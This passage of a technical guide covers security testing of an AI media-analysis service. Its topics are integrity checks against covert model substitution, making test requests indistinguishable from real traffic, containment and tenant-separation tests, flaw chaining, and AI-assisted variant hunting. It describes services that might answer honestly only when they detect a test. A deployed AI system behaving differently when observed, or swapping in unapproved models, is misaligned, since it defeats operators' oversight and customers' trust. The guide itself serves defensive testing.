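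Testers can make their requests harder to recognize as tests by using ordinary clips, normal accounts and irregular timing. Choosing which logged requests to check only after the answers have arrived is even better, because the provider can't know in advance which ones to answer honestly.

### Which methods work on pictures and sound

Most of these methods have been tried only on text:

| Method | What the tester needs | Models in the published tests |
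|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | The weights and the full prompt | Text |
| Re-running with fixed seeds | The weights, full prompt and seed | Text |
| AFTUNE | Recorded results and protected hardware at the provider | Text and still images |
| Sable | A proof from the provider | Text |

Solberg also mentions earlier proofs for convolutional networks, a type often used to recognise images. None of the published tests described here used audio.

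The text results may not apply to media. With a vision model, the tester's copy must process exactly the same pixels as the provider's, so a small difference in decoding or resizing could cause false alarms. If the service returns only one label per picture, collecting 300 tokens may take 300 pictures. A twenty-minute transcript has about 4,000 tokens, but the recording largely determines the words, so two different speech models may produce almost the same text.

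Before relying on any of these methods, the operator should test it on a staging system with its own media. The operator can measure the false-alarm rate by running the approved model on every accepted type of hardware. Substituting a cheaper model for a known share of jobs then shows how many altered answers it takes to trigger an alarm.

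## Planning, running and judging the tests

The four properties depend on the same machines, so the operator of the example service needs one plan for all the tests. The plan should define what counts as a failure before testing starts, because it's easy to explain away an awkward result afterward.

| Property | Claim | Test | The claim is false if (test oracle) | Stop at once if | Evidence for a pass |
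|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | One customer within the limits can't make others' requests fail or arrive late, or push costs over budget | One account sends the most expensive permitted jobs while another submits a short clip on schedule | A scheduled clip fails or arrives late, or spending passes the cap | Real customers' jobs slow down, or the backlog reaches the agreed size | Times for every scheduled clip at the highest permitted load, plus the bill |
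| Containment | A compromised worker can read only its job's input, write only its result and contact only what the job needs | A harmless program in each type of worker tries to reach decoy files, credentials and internal addresses | The program reads or changes a decoy, or a listener records a connection | The program reaches real data | Refused attempts from every type of worker, and one permitted action that worked |
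| Separation | No customer can read, alter or reveal another's data, or affect another's results | Two accounts try each other's job numbers, send matching prompts and run jobs together | A gets B's marked phrase or a sign of what B sent, or A's jobs change B's results by more than rounding allows | A real customer's data appears | Refusals for every identifier, no shared cache entries, and equally accurate answers on quiet and busy servers |
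| Integrity | Every answer comes from the approved weights and settings, which nobody else can change | Testers put harmlessly altered models, labels and settings into a staging system | A server accepts an altered version, or the alarm comes too late | An altered version leaves the staging system | A refusal or timely alarm for every change, and none for the unaltered model |

The evidence has to include some successes, because a harmless program that crashes as soon as it starts makes no forbidden connections either.

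Floods should come late in the schedule because they cause timeouts that testers could mistake for refusals. Testers can then repeat a few of the other tests during a flood to find problems that would not appear under normal load. For example, an overloaded service may send jobs to spare servers that run an old model, or restart workers in a way that reuses memory.

### Permission and scope

An operator can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. The example service rents its accelerators, fetches files from customers' websites and might send extra work to an outside model provider. The owner of each of these outside systems must separately agree to the test. The written permission should list the systems, accounts, dates and maximum load, and name someone who can stop the test at any hour.

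Denial-of-service tests need the most care, since a flood can slow service for other people who share the same network or machines. Large cloud providers generally forbid simulated floods without prior arrangement, so the operator has to check the provider's current terms.

A staging system avoids most of this risk. If it has 4 model servers and the real service has 40, the same flood is ten times as large relative to capacity. If the second account's clips still arrive on time, that is encouraging for the full service. But staging won't reveal a bottleneck in the production database that all 40 servers share. Finding one requires a smaller test on the real service, run at a quiet hour with a low request limit.

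The ceiling has to allow for the backlog that remains after the flood stops. If the operator will accept one minute of recovery at the stage that clears its backlog at two jobs a second, the testers must stop the flood when 120 jobs are waiting. A flood that raises arrivals to 12 jobs a second reaches that point in one minute.

The break-in through OpenAI's forum shows how a supplier's system can complicate testing. OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty but said it covered only the flaw on its own side, because its rules excluded the forum. rootxharsh and colleagues reported the other flaw separately to Discourse, which hosted the forum and had a fix ready two days later.

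A strict scope would have kept the researchers, but not real attackers, out of the forum, and OpenAI might not have learned of the login flaw. The operator can look for such flaws within a strict scope by assuming that the supplier has already lost control of its system. OpenAI could have issued itself the kind of login token the forum received and checked what else it gave access to. That would probably have exposed the excessive permissions without touching Discourse's servers.

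### Test accounts, decoys and harmless proof

Testers should create their accounts through the ordinary sign-up page, because an account that an engineer sets up by hand may have different permissions. The operator should tell its support staff which accounts belong to the testers.

Decoy records let testers prove access without reading anyone's data. The operator plants a file in account B, a row in the results database and a fake credential on a worker, each with its own random phrase. Six words chosen at random from a list of 7,776 give more than 10²³ possible phrases, so a match elsewhere would not be due to chance. For spoken phrases, the testers first check that B's own transcript gets the words right, because a transcription error could make them miss a leak when they search account A's results.

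A decoy record can reveal a leak only from the place where the operator put it. It also has to look like an ordinary record to the software, because a "test" flag might change how the service handles it.

Testers should do as little as possible to prove they have access. In the OpenAI case, the researchers used a harmless pull request to show that they could reach the internal repository, without reading sensitive code. But they also went into employees' accounts that afternoon to demonstrate the impact, although they had already submitted a report in the morning. They stopped all testing at about 15:30 UTC. The rules for a commissioned test should set out in advance how far testers may go after the first success. Testers can use the account of a colleague who has agreed to it, and prove that they can write files by creating an empty one with an agreed name.

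If a real customer's data appears anyway, the testers stop, record where and when they saw it, and tell the operator. They shouldn't keep a copy as evidence.

### Rating findings and chains

Severity scores in public advisories usually come from CVSS, a standard that rates flaws from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access and favorable conditions they need, and how badly the flaw damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, and scores of 9.0 or higher are critical.

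Suppose testers find two flaws in the example service. A status page shows every customer the numbers of all running jobs, and the download function checks that a key is valid without checking who owns the job:

| Finding | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status page lists all running jobs | An ordinary key | Other customers' job numbers | 4.3 |
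| Download doesn't check the owner | An ordinary key and a job number | That job's result | 5.3 |
| Both together | An ordinary key | Up to 40,000 results a day | 6.5 |

Together, the flaws in the first two rows let any customer get every customer's results. An engineer who reads the rows separately might postpone both repairs, because job numbers contain no footage and nobody can guess a long random one.

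The combined score is still only medium, because CVSS doesn't measure how many customers lose their data. A service that handles security footage should treat this chain as critical anyway. The operator therefore needs its own severity scale, based on which of the four claims fails and for how many customers.

Testers can find chains by recording what each flaw requires and what it provides, as in the table. Two flaws link when one provides what the other requires. This record is most useful when there are many findings, because 20 findings make 190 pairs and few teams would try them all. Fixing either flaw breaks the chain, but the operator should fix both because job numbers can leak in other ways.

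Testers can also exaggerate by linking flaws that can't be combined in an attack. They should demonstrate the whole chain on decoy records or label it unproven.

### Retesting for variants

A repair often removes one instance of a mistake and leaves others. vLLM's developers had to repair its link fetching five times. A retest should therefore go beyond the original request:

1. Run the original test on the old version, to confirm that it still detects the flaw, and then on the new one.
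2. Try the same action through every other route, such as bulk jobs and live connections.
3. Look for the same mistake in other programs that do a similar job.
4. Check that ordinary files still work.

The third step matters because AI projects keep solving the same problems independently. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, surveyed 688 open-source repositories and collected 251 publicly disclosed flaws from 18 projects. For 232 of the flaws, the public record explained how an attacker could trigger them. Several patterns recurred:

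| Pattern | Flaws | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausting a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Getting around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Making a server fetch an attacker's link | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe loading of model files | 9 | 5 |

All four flaws threaten a media-analysis service. The link-fetching flaw is the most widespread, so an operator who reads about it in one program should check every other program that downloads media.

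The same mistake can look different in another program's code. LLaMA-Factory, a program for training models, passed a path chosen by the user to an unsafe loading function. A similar program, ms-swift, put the path into a command that started another process, which loaded the file unsafely. A tool that followed only calls between functions could have missed the flaw in ms-swift.

Dong and colleagues built a system of AI agents, InfraScope, to search for such variants. One agent works out how a known flaw operates and maps the new program. Another searches the parts that do similar work, and a third tries to confirm each suspicion in an isolated container. They gave it eight known flaws and 20 repositories, and compared it with two other tools:

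| Tool | Correct reports | False reports | Missed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 | 15 million |

About 77 per cent of InfraScope's reports were correct, compared with 39 per cent of Claude Code's, which saves people a lot of checking. But InfraScope found only 35 per cent of the 69 known variants. The true share may be lower, because the list of known variants came from candidates that the tools had raised.

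Most of the flaws InfraScope missed were in code it had not examined. It examined each repository in at most three rounds, which was too few to reach the relevant files in GPT-SoVITS, the voice-imitation program. With a higher limit, it reported the GPT-SoVITS flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. Many false reports involved features that were supposed to run code, such as a notebook for authorised users.

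A variant search can therefore find more flaws with little effort, but it provides only weak evidence that none remain. The eight known flaws also didn't include resource exhaustion or missing ownership checks, so the experiment didn't measure a success rate for either. Testers still need to check for both directly.

### Whether AI services need a new kind of testing

Most published flaws in AI software are of familiar kinds. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 security advisories mentioning language-model components that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. It found no new class of coding weakness. The most common were code injection (24 advisories), unsafe deserialisation (22) and command injection (22), which are all much older than language models. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers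 collected them, so operators can't rely on patches alone.

This supports Sinha and colleagues' view that AI red teaming should be part of ordinary security testing. An operator who can afford only one team should probably hire people who know parsers, networks and access control.

The evidence is biased toward faults in code, though, because GitHub's advisories describe faults in software packages, and analysts label them with an existing catalogue of weaknesses. A picture that doubles the length of an answer might never get an advisory, because no line of code is wrong. The same might be true of a leak that occurs because an operator sends every customer's prompts through one provider account. Also, 35 of the 295 advisories concerned packages that had little to do with language models.

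Shifat and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 100 advisories by OWASP's risks for language-model applications. Supply-chain problems appeared in 44 and unbounded consumption in 17. Several risks appeared together in 37 advisories. For example, an attacker's prompt might influence a model's output, which another program then runs as a command. A tester who checked only the model or only the program could miss that path.

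The main new difficulty in testing a media-analysis service is recognising a failure. A stolen file is obvious, but a summary that omits one visitor could result from a cache fault, an altered model or an ordinary mistake. Testers need conventional skills to attack the service, and some knowledge of statistics and models to judge its answers.

### What a clean result means

The limit of 1 per cent given earlier for 300 clean searches of GPU memory assumes that each trial has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of 300 successes is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the limit holds with 95 per cent confidence. The same calculation works for any such random trials and gives a limit of roughly 3/n for n clean trials.

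At 60 requests a minute, 300 trials take five minutes. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would take more than eight hours and lower the bound on the failure rate to 0.01 per cent, or four failures a day on the example service.

These bounds apply only to trials like the ones in the test. Testers who used short clips from one camera have learned little about hour-long recordings. Running the same clip 300 times also doesn't count as 300 independent trials.

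The bound does not limit how often an attacker who adapts will succeed, however many random trials it is based on. Random files will probably miss a rare trigger, like the badge in the earlier example, but an attacker who has read the decoder's code can build a file that triggers a fault. An attacker can also use each refusal to adjust the next request.

The operator can check how well the testers find flaws by planting harmless ones in the staging system. If the testers find seven of ten planted flaws, they probably miss some real ones too. Real flaws may be harder to find, because the operator can plant only the kinds it has already thought of.

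A report of a clean result should state what access the testers had, how long they spent and which versions they tested. The result becomes less useful with every new decoder, model or route into the service. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Even without this proof, an operator that replaces its decoders every month should repeat the containment tests monthly.

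### What NIST, MITRE ATLAS and the EU's AI Act ask for

At the start of December 2026, none of these gives an operator a finished list of tests. (An executive order of 29 September tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so recent NIST titles use the new term.)

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, finalized in March 2025, provides a shared vocabulary for attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST published a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft concentrates on AI agents, so much of the new material may matter little to a service that only describes videos.

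NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will be more practical. The overlays adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI, and cover model weights and configuration settings. So far, NIST has released only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline (NIST, 2026) assumes that an organisation already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system, so an operator that hasn't fixed its ownership checks should start with the general catalogue.

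NIST also published a preliminary Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. One of its three parts deals with securing the components of AI systems (NIST, 2025). A workshop in January 2026 gathered comments for the next draft.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS sets no requirements, but testers can compare their plan with it to find attacks they've forgotten. Covering every entry wouldn't prove that a service is secure.

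Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, will be binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must be as resilient as possible to faults, and must resist outsiders who exploit flaws to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers also need measures against poisoned models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements overlap with all four claims, but the article sets no response times or failure rates. Nolte and colleagues conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the article requires resilience against disruptions to performance, and they identify shortcomings in the provisions.

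The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A service that identifies people remotely by their faces would probably fall under the 2027 date, and one built into a medical device under the 2028 date. A service that summarises a shop's footage would probably fall under neither.

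A provider that follows the EU's official harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Until one appears for cybersecurity, the provider of a high-risk service must choose its own thresholds and be ready to justify them to a regulator.
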